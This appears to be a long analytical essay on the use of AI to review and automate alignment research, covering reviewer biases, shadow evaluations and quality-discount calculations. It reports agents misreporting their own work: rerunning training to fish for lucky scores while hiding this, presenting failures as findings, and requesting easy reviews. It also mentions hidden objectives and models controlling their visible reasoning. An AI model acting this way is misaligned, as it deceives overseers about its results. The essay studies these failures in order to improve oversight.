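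*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that the models find the source of their disagreement and try to settle it between themselves. The judge then checks what they agreed instead of picking a winner. This suits judges who can't follow a long debate, but models can agree for bad reasons. When Carro and colleagues had panels of three identical AI judges discuss a debate, those in the minority often gave in, and they gave up a right answer more often than a wrong one (25.8% against 17.7%).

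### Setting up a review

The evidence supports some simple precautions for anyone using AI to check a piece of conceptual research.

The reviewer should be a fresh instance of the model, with no record of producing the work. A person should write its instructions, since Greenblatt's agents sometimes asked their reviewers for an easy review. This person should ask for objections they can check, such as ones that quote a passage or give a concrete counterexample. They can then reject bad objections before the author writes a paragraph answering each one.

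An AI reviewer should not see the author's summary. For an experiment, a person can give the reviewer the data, code and logs without the report, ask what they show, and compare its answer with the author's claims. A conceptual paper is harder to separate from its write-up, but a person can remove the abstract, the conclusion and phrases such as "we have shown", then ask the reviewer for the strongest conclusion the remaining argument supports. If that conclusion is weaker than the author's, someone should find out why.

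AI reviewers are more useful when the prompt names the fault to look for. "Review this paper" tends to produce general comments, while "list every sentence in which 'honest' appears and say what it means there" gives the reviewer a definite task. Reviews are cheap enough to run a separate one for each warning sign. However, models asked to find a fault may invent one, so it helps to ask the same question about a few papers that experts consider sound. If the reviewer reports the fault in those too, its report is weak evidence that the original paper has it.

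A panel of AI reviewers should include models from different developers, and each model should finish its review before seeing the others'. Baumann and colleagues found that AI reviewers' scores correlated 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. In Kim and colleagues' study, two AI reviewers of the same paper made overlapping points 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two humans. Mixing models helps somewhat. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, discussion improved the accuracy of mixed panels of seven AI judges from 58.3% to 64.3%, but didn't improve single-model panels. The quality of the models also matters. In the Counterexample Game, a mixed group of older models produced fewer valid counterexamples than Opus 4.5 did alone (21% against 36%).

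AI reviewers from different model families can still miss many of the same weaknesses. Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #20* (2026) describes a study by Yuxiang Wei and colleagues, who had eight models from different families review 1,404 machine-learning papers. Together, the eight models missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had found. When the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the humans' ratings. A company therefore still needs people to check a safety argument for problems, even if eight AI reviewers find nothing seriously wrong with it.

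## Testing the system that produced the work

If neither people nor AI reviewers can tell whether an argument is sound, a developer can still check how often its author has been right before, just as patients who can't judge a diagnosis can consider how the doctor's earlier ones turned out. Carlsmith calls this process-focused evaluation. It suits AI systems better than doctors in one respect, because a tester can give hundreds of problems to fresh copies of the same system. Carlsmith thinks that if the system isn't scheming, experiments on its behaviour can be very powerful evidence, even if researchers see little of what happens inside it.

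### From questions with answers to questions without

The tester asks the system questions whose answers the tester knows but the system doesn't. If the system does well, the tester infers that it will also do well on questions nobody can answer yet.

Bowkis and colleagues analyse this step for training, and their analysis also applies to testing. They call the job people want done the true task, and the easier job that stands in for it the training proxy. In their example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly, and the proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty tests. For success on the proxy to be good evidence about the true task, three things must hold:

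1. Systems that do well on the proxy also do well on the true task.
2. This link survives the move from training to real use.
3. The system's performance survives the move too.

Bowkis and colleagues worry less about the move to real use, since developers can keep training a system on data from its actual work. The link between the two tasks is harder to establish, because someone has to grade the true task to measure it. Suppose a test meant to measure honesty instead measures how often a model hedges. A system could be trained to predict the test's results perfectly without learning anything useful about honesty.

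The tester also needs many questions. A system that errs 14% of the time still has about a 5% chance of answering 20 questions without a mistake, so a perfect score rules out only error rates above about 14% with 95% confidence. Ruling out error rates above 1% with the same confidence takes about 300 questions answered without a mistake. Alignment research has few settled conceptual questions, so testers will have to borrow from other fields, which makes the questions less like the ones they care about.

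### Research questions somebody has already settled

A tester can take questions from research finished after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. Unpublished papers are even better. The tester gives the system the research question and a realistic budget, keeps the answer off any network the system can reach, and asks the original researchers to grade the result.

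Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues call these tests shadow evaluations in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. For each paper, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage and separate credits for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall.

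The agents' first ideas closely resembled those of the human authors. The agents then tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented the negative results as real findings, though the tests were too weak to support them. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. They had been instructed to consult AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human authors raised later. The agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds, and the agents responded to the criticism by adding caveats.

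Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. But a second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in nearly all the same ways. Somewhat reassuringly, both the human authors and the AI reviewers noticed that these agents could not do the research.

In a similar test by Epoch AI, the agents' reports were more misleading. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked models to invent a training technique to match the gains of one in a recent paper they had not seen. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of processor time. Sol's method achieved 35% of the paper's gains on a generous reading, or 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method achieved none of the gains.

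Both models nevertheless reported improvements. They had rerun almost the same training many times, which can make a useless method look good by chance. If a method's score varies randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points too high. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), but its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's write-up left them out.

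Owen and Bye could see from the transcripts that both models recognised the reruns would inflate their scores. Testers may not be able to rely on transcripts to reveal this for long, because the UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. Records of what an agent ran are harder to dispute. *Into the Unknown* reports that coding agents in one benchmark produced fabricated or invalidated results in roughly 80% of tasks, so a tester should rerun the important experiments before grading the paper.

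Questions of this kind also become less useful once the research they are based on enters models' training data. While Owen and Bye were finishing their study, developers released models whose training data probably included the paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the published technique. It never mentioned the technique, although it had searched the code for its name. Even models with knowledge of the paper didn't match its results. An AI company could maintain a supply of new questions by keeping some of its own finished research unpublished and out of training data.

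A version that takes less work hides only part of a paper. The blog post *can frontier models autocomplete safety research* describes a test on four alignment papers. A model divided each paper into claims and hid everything except the headline result. Seven models then proposed up to 64 follow-up experiments per attempt, and a judge model checked which of the hidden experiments they had proposed. Together, the seven models proposed all eight hidden experiments from one paper but only two of seven from another. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched or beat Fable 5 on all four papers.

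A proposal that isn't in the paper may still be a good experiment, so a low score doesn't prove poor judgement. The samples were also small. The post checked for memorised papers by asking the models whether they recognised the text, but a reader found a fault in this check. Claude Haiku 4.5 said it recognised a paper published two months after Haiku's release. The reader suggested giving each model a paper's title and authors, asking it to recall details, and comparing its answers with guesses from a model too old to have seen the paper.

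### Predicting results and forecasting harder problems

Predictions are quicker to grade than papers. A tester describes an experiment whose result nobody has published, asks the system how likely each outcome is, and waits for the result. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. A system that always answers 50% scores 0.25, so a useful system has to score below that.

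Bowkis and colleagues suggest that practice at predicting the results of alignment experiments might help a system predict whether a model will scheme in deployment. They also propose asking the system about results that depend on one another. Suppose two experiments each have a 20% chance of failing. If the failures are unrelated, both will fail 4% of the time. If both experiments rest on the same doubtful assumption and nothing else can go wrong, both will fail 20% of the time. A system could give the correct chance of failure for each experiment and still answer 4% for the pair. It would then be far too confident in a safety case that needs only one of the two to work.

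A tester can also use results on easier problems to forecast performance on harder ones. The tester sorts graded problems by difficulty, forecasts the error rate on the hardest ones from the rest, and compares the forecast with the grades. Suppose a system errs on 5% of problems that take an expert one hour, 10% of those that take four hours and 20% of those that take sixteen. The error rate doubles whenever the time quadruples, so the forecast for 64-hour problems is 40%.

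The comparison works only while the graders can find the errors. If they miss half of the errors in the 64-hour problems, they will record 20% and conclude that the system has stopped getting worse. Training on approval makes this more likely, because it leaves the errors that graders miss. The tester should run this check in a field where graders remain reliable at the hardest level, such as mathematics checked with Lean. The tester can't assume that the same curve applies to arguments.

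### Work that an expert can grade

Bowkis and colleagues recommend testing the system on questions whose answers are hard for a novice to judge but easy for an expert. Their reason is that a novice reviewing an AI's answer in an unfamiliar field is in much the same position as a safety researcher reviewing an argument about superintelligence. Novices accept or reject the system's answers, with whatever help they would normally have, and an expert judges the same answers separately. The results show how often the system is right and how often the novices accept a wrong answer. The test can't cover arguments that no human expert can follow.

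Epoch AI has had experts grade AI work on a larger scale, using tasks from its own staff's jobs. In the first round, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and Epoch judged the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of these standards on average. Their output would have needed revision on every task. They did better on clearly defined work such as coding than on work that needed judgement.

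In one case, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot study of other models but allowed them too little text, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Like the neurotransmitter experiment, the study measured the wrong thing. The numbers were accurate, so checking only the arithmetic would not have revealed the error.

In the November round, Hong graded six models by hand, and none met the standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. The index uses tasks with known answers, so this is direct evidence that models with equal results on such tasks can differ greatly on work that is harder to check. The models also preferred their own output to better human work. A system that does this can't be relied on to choose the best of several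 drafts, or to notice that a colleague has refuted it.

These scores may rise quickly. If the two rounds are comparable, the best Claude model's score rose 17 points in about a month. Epoch has already dropped the task of making basic charts because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first attempt.

METR also looked for a gap between checkable work and judgement. It is known for a chart of how long a task AI systems can complete, measured by the time the task takes humans. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated this work with longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the results on two tasks that needed judgement. Models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. They also designed new evaluations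 of AI systems, none of which METR's staff considered useful.

Designing a useful evaluation is the more worrying of the two tasks, because somebody has to decide what is worth measuring before there is anything to score. Scoring arguments is similar to what the Conceptual Reasoning Index measures, and models have been improving steadily on that. Designing an evaluation is closer to Bowkis and colleagues' example of a true task, an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest.

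In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found a similar contrast in political science when they compared AI proposals with a leading scholar's published work. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. A system may therefore be trustworthy for one part of a research project and not for another, so a tester should grade the parts separately.

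### Does training on checkable problems carry over?

Developers can train models extensively on mathematics and code because a program can check the answers. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that enough of this training will also improve work that nobody can check, as some people expect. Models have become good at some fuzzy tasks, such as writing, but people can usually recognise good writing, so developers could train on their judgements directly. If that is why models improved, their progress on writing is no reason to expect the same where human judgement is systematically wrong.

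In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), Yin, Fu and colleagues ran a controlled test with small models. They trained one copy of a model on 5,000 mathematics problems and rewarded it when its final answer was correct. They trained another copy on 5,000 open-ended chat requests, using a reward model trained on human preferences. Then they tested both copies on both kinds of task.

| Test | Before training | After training on mathematics | After training on chat |
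|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| HumanEval (code) | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 |
| Arena-Hard (open-ended) | 26.5 | 64.2 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics improved scores on both open-ended tests, by 45% as much as chat training did on one and 71% as much on the other. Training on more checkable questions didn't close the gap. A model that other researchers had trained on 46 times as many, from a wide range of subjects, scored about the same as the copy trained on mathematics.

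This is weak evidence about conceptual research. Another AI model graded the open-ended answers by choosing the one it preferred, which clearly favors a copy trained to satisfy a reward model. The copy trained on mathematics may have written answers that were just as sound but less pleasing. Finding out would require repeating the experiment with expert ratings of arguments, such as those in Cooper's dataset, as the final test.

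### What a famous theorem is evidence of

The best argument for trusting these systems is what they have already done. An AI that helped prove the Riemann hypothesis must be doing more than producing plausible text, because Lean rejects proofs that are plausible but invalid. It must be able to pursue a long line of reasoning, notice when a step fails and try something else. Conceptual research needs the same abilities, so a critic who attributes every bad AI argument to an inability to reason has to explain how AI systems helped prove theorems.

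But Lean checked those theorems. Suppose a developer thinks three possibilities are equally likely: the system only produces plausible text, it reasons well only where something checks its answers, or it reasons well everywhere. A proof of a famous theorem all but rules out the first, so the chance that the system reasons well everywhere rises from a third to about a half. A hundred more theorems would leave it there, because a system that reasons well only where something checks its answers would prove them too.

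Real systems won't fit exactly into one of these categories, and Yin's results suggest that skill carries over in part. The calculation still shows that useful evidence has to come from tasks that a system would probably fail if it worked carefully only when a checker was verifying its work. Shadow evaluations fit this description better than theorems do, and the agents failed them, though newer models have appeared since. Ryan Greenblatt's impression that models barely tried on conceptual tasks is similar evidence.

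The checker also affects which results people see. GPT-6 Astra's 66 failed attempts at Erdős problems misled nobody because Lean had to accept each proof, whereas a failed argument in prose can still become a paper. Chen and colleagues similarly chose alignment failures with public benchmarks so that a benchmark, not a fallible person, would decide whether a fix worked. They contrast these failures with problems such as eliciting latent knowledge, which have no such benchmark.

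The theorems are therefore good evidence that a system can do sound conceptual work, but much weaker evidence that any particular argument it gives a developer is sound.

### Testing the people who rely on the system

A system's record also depends on whether the people grading it notice its mistakes. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* describes a proposal to test this by giving AI safety researchers faulty outputs, or a faulty model, without telling them. Researchers who miss fairly simple flaws are unlikely to find subtle ones, though even those who catch every simple flaw may still miss subtle ones.

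The proposal's author now thinks it mostly doesn't work in its current form, though a similar approach might. One foreseeable difficulty is that few people work on alignment, so the samples would be small. Even if none of ten researchers noticed a flaw, their true chance of noticing it could be as high as 26%. The organisers would also have to reveal each flaw before anybody built on it, and after the first round participants would read everything with more suspicion than usual.

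The author also suggests skipping the experiment and working on remedies, on the assumption that researchers are bad at finding flaws in AI output. The journal experiments with planted errors make that assumption reasonable. But a company that wants to know whether a remedy works still has to measure how many flaws its staff miss with and without it.

In the author's view, a 2025 exercise by Marks and others is the closest anyone has come to trying the proposal. Several teams of interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of models, looked for a hidden objective in a model that the organisers had tampered with. This is a good test of whether people can investigate a suspicious system. It is weaker evidence about ordinary reading, because the teams were searching for a problem, which researchers usually aren't doing when they open their fortieth AI-written paper of the month.

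Bowkis and colleagues propose two exercises that come closer to ordinary work. In one, a team has an AI agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and a second team, with AI help, tries to find them. The organisers record which kinds of error each kind of review misses. In the other, non-experts work with AI agents on research problems solved after the models' training data ended. The organisers vary who reviews what and see which arrangement most often leads to the known answer. This tests the people and the AI together, which matters because a company that acts on AI-written research relies on both.

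## How much unverifiable output lowers estimates of research delivered

A company that halts at near-human AI to spend the time on alignment research needs to know how much sound research its staff can pick out and use. This may be a small fraction of the papers its AI researchers produce, which are easy to count. That fraction is the quality discount. If it is 0.07, 10,000 papers count as about 700 sound ones.

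Nobody has measured the discount for conceptual alignment research, so the inputs in the calculations below are illustrative unless the text cites a measurement. The results show how the inputs combine, but they are not forecasts.

### What gets through review

Let p be the base rate, the share of papers that are sound before anyone reviews them. Reviewers accept a share a of the sound papers and a share b of the unsound ones, so b is the false acceptance rate. Of the papers they accept, the sound share is

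pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

If p = 0.3, a = 0.8 and b = 0.4, then 300 of every 1,000 papers are sound, and reviewers accept 240 of those. They also accept 280 of the 700 unsound papers. So 240 of the 520 accepted papers, or 46%, are sound. That is higher than the 30% among all papers, but an accepted paper is still more likely to be unsound than sound.

The assumed value of p = 0.3 is close to the rate in the Gemini study of Erdős problems, where experts found 31.5% of the candidate solutions they graded to be technically correct. But only 6.5% answered the question Erdős had meant, and with p = 0.065 the sound share of accepted papers drops to 12%. Newer systems would probably do better, though conceptual research is harder to get right than a well-posed mathematics problem.

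The value of b may be too low. Reviewers for the BMJ typically noticed between a quarter and a third of planted errors, so a paper with a single fatal flaw might get past one reviewer about 70% of the time. With b = 0.7, the sound share is 33%, hardly better than with no review.

Review also weakens if authors can keep trying. A human author whose paper is rejected loses months, whereas an AI system can send the same paper to a different reviewer the next morning. If the system submits each paper up to five times with its flaw intact, and each verdict is independent of the others, the chance that somebody eventually accepts it is

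- for a sound paper, 1 − 0.2⁵, or more than 99.9%
- for an unsound paper, 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%.

The share of accepted papers that are sound falls from 46% to 32%. This can happen without anyone intending it, as long as the company's software returns rejected papers to the queue.

Independent verdicts are the worst case here. If every reviewer would reach the same verdict on a paper, resubmission would change nothing and the share would stay at 46%. Real reviewers are somewhere in between. A company should allow resubmission, because it helps when the author has fixed the flaw, but should attach the earlier reviews and require the author to state what has changed.

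The company can also require two independent acceptances. Sound papers then pass 64% of the time and unsound ones 16%, which raises the sound share of accepted papers to 63%. But the company accepts only 192 of the 300 sound papers, down from 240, and many papers need a second review.

### More papers than people can read

So far, reviewers have had time for everything. Now let the AI researchers write 10,000 papers in a year. The company employs 100 qualified reviewers, each with 1,500 hours a year for reading, and a careful review takes 50 hours. Together the reviewers can read

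100 × 1,500 / 50 = 3,000 papers.

If reviewers choose which papers to read at random, they accept 720 sound papers and 840 unsound ones. Of the 3,000 sound papers in the full 10,000, they wrongly reject 180 and never open 2,100. The quality discount is 720 / 10,000, or about 0.07, not counting the harm from the 840 unsound papers they accept.

That damage is hard to quantify. Other researchers waste months building on an unsound paper, or a company drops a precaution because of it. Let h be the average harm from accepting one unsound paper, measured in sound papers. The net value of the year's research is 720 − 840h. With h = 0.5 it is 300 papers, or 3% of the original count. It reaches zero at h = 0.86, and above that the company would have done better to accept nothing. Individual papers may differ greatly from this average, because most unsound papers will probably do no harm, while one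 that persuades a company to deploy a dangerous system could do more harm than all the others put together.

Writing 20,000 papers instead of 10,000 would only add to the unread pile. Managers seeing this may ask reviewers to hurry. At 25 hours a paper, reviewers could read 6,000. But if haste raises the false acceptance rate from 0.4 to 0.6, they would accept 1,440 sound papers and 2,520 unsound ones. With h = 0.5, the net value would fall from 300 to 180, even though the company would record more than twice as many accepted papers.

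Choosing better papers to read is a more promising response. An AI filter might select 3,000 papers, half of them sound. Reviewers would then accept 1,200 sound papers and 600 unsound ones, for a net value of 900. To do this, the filter would have to keep half of the sound papers and only 21% of the unsound ones. A filter that misses the same errors as the author would tend to keep the papers whose errors are hardest to see, so the reviewers' error rate might also rise.

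Whether to read papers twice depends on h. With time for 3,000 readings, reviewers could read 1,974 papers once and reread the 1,026 they had accepted, ending up with 379 sound papers and 221 unsound ones. This result is worth slightly less than the result of reading 3,000 papers once if h = 0.5, and considerably more if h = 1. The two policies break even at about h = 0.55. So a company that thinks accepted errors do a lot of harm should read fewer papers and reread the ones it accepts.

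### The part that does not get faster

Research projects also contain steps that AI may not speed up. If a share s of the work stays at its old speed and the rest goes k times faster, the whole project goes

1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

times faster. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. Take a project that used to last 100 weeks, 30 of them spent on conceptual work that people still have to do themselves. If AI does the other 70 weeks' work 30 times faster, that part takes 2.3 weeks and the project takes 32.3, so it goes 3.1 times faster. Infinitely fast experiments would raise this only to 3.3.

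The Decoder applies the same law to Anthropic and reports that human review of code has already become the bottleneck there. Code is comparatively easy to check, since reviewers can run it.

The model is too pessimistic if AI also speeds up conceptual work. If conceptual work went twice as fast, the project would go 5.8 times faster. The model is also too pessimistic if experiments can replace arguments, because researchers who can run 30 times as many experiments may be able to use tests to settle questions they would otherwise have debated. If half of the conceptual work became experimental in this way, the project would go 5.6 times faster.

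Amdahl's law assumes that no amount of one kind of work makes up for a shortage of another. Economists often use the Cobb–Douglas function instead, in which each input has a fixed weight and more of one partly compensates for less of another. With a weight of 0.7 on the work that is accelerated 30-fold, the overall speed-up is 30^0.7, or almost 11, compared with 3 under Amdahl's law. The difference comes entirely from how far experiments can substitute for conceptual judgement, which is one of the main things that optimists and pessimists about automated alignment disagree on. Experiments can replace most of the judgement needed to improve a benchmark score, but they help much less in deciding whether the benchmark measures honesty.

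The law can also overestimate the speed-up, because faster experiments produce more results that somebody has to interpret. If this adds ten weeks of human work to the project above, the speed-up drops from 3.1 to 2.4.

Multiplying this speed-up by the 0.07 discount from the previous calculation would count the shortage of human time twice, because both figures partly reflect it.

### Ten papers that share an assumption

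A company deciding whether to build a stronger system has to combine many research papers into one judgement about the risk. Bowkis and colleagues call this an overall safety assessment, meaning an estimate of the probability that the next system isn't scheming. They argue that this assessment can be badly wrong even if each paper in it is correct and reports its uncertainty honestly.

In one example, an AI system has written ten papers, each of which gives some evidence that its successor is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the risk looks low. But all ten may assume the same theory of how AI agents behave, and if that theory is wrong, the risk is much higher than it looks.

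As an invented example, suppose each paper has a 90% chance of a favourable result if the new system is safe and a 30% chance if it isn't. A favourable result is three times as likely if the system is safe, so one favourable paper multiplies the odds of safety by 3. Ten independent favourable papers multiply them by 3¹⁰, or 59,049. Someone who started at even odds would then put the chance that the system is unsafe at about 1 in 59,000.

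Now add a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false, and that its falsehood makes all ten papers favourable whatever the system is like. The chance of ten favourable papers is

- if the system is safe, 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9¹⁰ = 0.414
- if it is unsafe, 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ = 0.100.

The ten papers together now multiply the odds that the system is safe by only 4.1, so the person who started at even odds should think there is about a 1 in 5 chance that it is unsafe.

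Better papers would hardly raise the multiplier. If each had only a 3% chance of giving an unsafe system a favourable result, instead of 30%, the multiplier would still be 4.1, because almost all of the remaining doubt is about the assumption. Reducing the chance that the assumption is false from 10% to 1% would raise the multiplier to about 35. A second line of evidence would have a similar effect. If five papers rest on one assumption and five on an unrelated one, and each assumption has a 10% chance of being false, the ten papers together multiply the odds by 38.

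More papers of the same kind can weaken the case. In this model, four favourable papers multiply the odds by 6.4, ten by 4.1 and twenty by 2.1. Each paper from a safe system has a 10% chance of being unfavourable, so a long run of only favourable papers suggests that they could not have come out any other way. An unfavourable paper can therefore strengthen the case. If a false assumption makes each paper favourable 99% of the time instead of always, nine favourable papers out of ten multiply the odds by about 39, compared with 4.5 for ten out of ten.

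Researchers should therefore try their methods on a model they know to be unsafe, such as one they have deliberately trained to misbehave. If all ten methods still give favourable results, an assumption they share is wrong. If they don't, that is only somewhat reassuring, because the assumption may hold for the deliberately trained model and fail for the new one.

Bowkis and colleagues trace correlated errors to three sources. AI agents share weights, training data and often a reward model, whose biases they all inherit. Human reviewers also have biases in common, and researchers in the same field use each other's methods and concepts. Human research already has the last two problems, but not the first, because each researcher has a different brain.

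Some links between papers are easy to see, as when two papers use the same technique for looking inside a model. Others don't show up when papers are compared two at a time. For example, three papers might each have a 50% chance of being wrong, with any two of them independent, but the third wrong exactly when only one of the other two is. The chance that at least two are wrong is then 75%, compared with 50% if all three were independent. Links can also appear suddenly. If a new system learns to influence its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't fails at the same moment.

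Bowkis and colleagues mention a remedy from safety engineering, the Bayesian belief network. This is a diagram that connects each conclusion to the assumptions behind it and attaches a probability to each. It can only include assumptions that somebody has noticed. If ten papers were known to depend on one theory, they would all connect to a single point in the diagram, and the calculation would give 4.1 rather than 59,049.

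Another option is to rely on fewer papers. A safety case that rests on three papers has fewer possible links than one that rests on three thousand, and reviewers could spend weeks on each paper. But if an AI agent chooses the three, the company has to trust the agent's judgement about which papers matter, and that judgement is as hard to check as the research.

Bowkis and colleagues also propose compactification, in which an agent would periodically write a few new papers meant to capture the findings of a large body of research. A second agent would read only these papers and try to predict the conclusions of the originals, and developers could train the first agent to make those predictions more accurate. People would then have much less to read. Because this training rewards faithfulness to the original research, a good compact version will assume a false theory if all the original papers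 do. But people would be more likely to notice and question that theory in five papers than in five thousand.

They also call for new forms of scalable oversight that can combine uncertain and related answers, though this is only a research proposal so far.

### Which inputs matter most

The following table returns to the company with 100 reviewers and changes one input at a time. Net value is in sound papers.

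| Change | Sound papers accepted | Unsound papers accepted | Sound share | Net value if h = 0.5 | Net value if h = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 720 | 840 | 46% | 300 | −120 |
| AI writes twice as many papers | 720 | 840 | 46% | 300 | −120 |
| Twice as many reviewers | 1,440 | 1,680 | 46% | 600 | −240 |
| Reviewers accept every sound paper (a = 1) | 900 | 840 | 52% | 480 | 60 |
| Half the false acceptance rate (b = 0.2) | 720 | 420 | 63% | 510 | 300 |
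| Twice the base rate (p = 0.6) | 1,440 | 480 | 75% | 1,200 | 960 |

The number of papers written is the easiest input to measure and increase, but it makes no difference once reviewers are fully occupied. The base rate makes the most difference, because a more reliable author replaces unsound papers with sound ones. Hiring more reviewers of the same quality helps or hurts depending on h, because it scales up the net benefit or harm of the existing reviewers' work.

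So a company should spend first on making the author more reliable, then on reviewers who miss less, and only then on more reviewers. To tell whether the author is becoming more reliable, the company has to grade some of the research very carefully, using a sample small enough to afford. Having several experts grade each of two hundred randomly chosen papers would give a rough estimate of p.

The chance that the papers share a false assumption matters more to the final safety assessment than any number in the table.

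### What published estimates count

Most published figures on automated research cover AI development as a whole, of which alignment research is only a small part. They differ considerably in how much they account for quality.

The best-known estimate comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, and people supervised the work. Because the figure describes only who led the work, it would be the same if half of the results were wrong. Anthropic also published measures of how people oversee its agents and how it divides its computing power, but neither counts sound results.

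To see how much quality could matter, suppose that 46% of the work Claude led was sound and that 70% of the other work was. Claude would then have led about 19% of the sound work. The 46% and 70% are invented, and the true discount is probably smaller, because most AI development is engineering and experiments that people can test. The same calculation for conceptual research would start from a much less certain base.

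Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that a typical engineer at the company merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity. Redwood Research had earlier guessed that engineers might be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, since AI makes it easy to write a lot of code that isn't worth much.

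Anthropic also asked 130 of its research staff to estimate their own output. The median answer was about four times what they would have produced without AI. The question sensibly covered only the kinds of project they would have worked on anyway, since otherwise people count extra tasks that nobody would have done before. But the answers are self-reports, and staff who miss an error will count the faulty work as output. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. METR (2026), reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report, judged that its staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and partly because people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

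A third figure is Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks, which was 76% by May 2026, up from about 26% half a year earlier. Another copy of Claude judged the sessions, counting one as a success if the agent had clearly done what the user wanted without needing corrections. This method is reasonable for code, because faulty code tends to fail visibly. On conceptual work, however, it would count a flawed argument as a success if the argument convinced both the user and the judge, since neither would see a need for corrections.

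The same article describes a project in which Anthropic asked AI agents how well a weak model could supervise a stronger one. It measured progress as the share closed of the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, for about $18,000. But their result did not transfer cleanly to the large models that the company sells. Anyone who counted the project as 97% of a solution would have had to lower that estimate, and could do so only because somebody was able to test the method on a large model.

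METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closest to accounting for quality, because its main measure is whether the models got better. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Bad ideas don't raise benchmark scores for long, so this kind of estimate leaves out most of the wasted work that a count of papers or code would include.

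It also has weaknesses. The figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from every developer. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outside readers have to judge the conclusion largely by what they think of METR. Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so it is unclear how far the findings apply to messier work. The summary line of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) omits that qualification, saying only that Anthropic is developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago.

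Whether AI speeds up Anthropic's research by slightly less or slightly more than a factor of two now matters for policy. In August, Anthropic publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version of the report put the central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. None of these figures measures how much faster safety research was going.

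Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers must get through their work for overall AI progress to double in speed. Models improve through more computing power as well as better algorithms, so algorithms must improve two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing count equally, in a Cobb–Douglas function like the one above, researchers must get through their work four to nine times as fast (the square of two to three). Good ideas also become harder to find, so Cotra guesses, with a lot of uncertainty, that the figure today is about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of twelve times.

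Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a lower figure, a guess that researchers working about five times as fast would be enough to double progress. On either estimate, most of the extra labour does not lead to better models, even though researchers in that field can test almost every idea. An estimate for alignment research has to start from the same loss and then subtract a further discount for the quality of work that nobody can test.

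One can use Amdahl's law to calculate the overall speedup from these figures, keeping the invented 30% for conceptual work. If the experimental part of alignment research went twice as fast, in line with METR's estimate, the whole would go 1.5 times as fast. If the experimental part went ten times as fast, in line with Cotra's figure for labour, the whole would go 2.7 times as fast.

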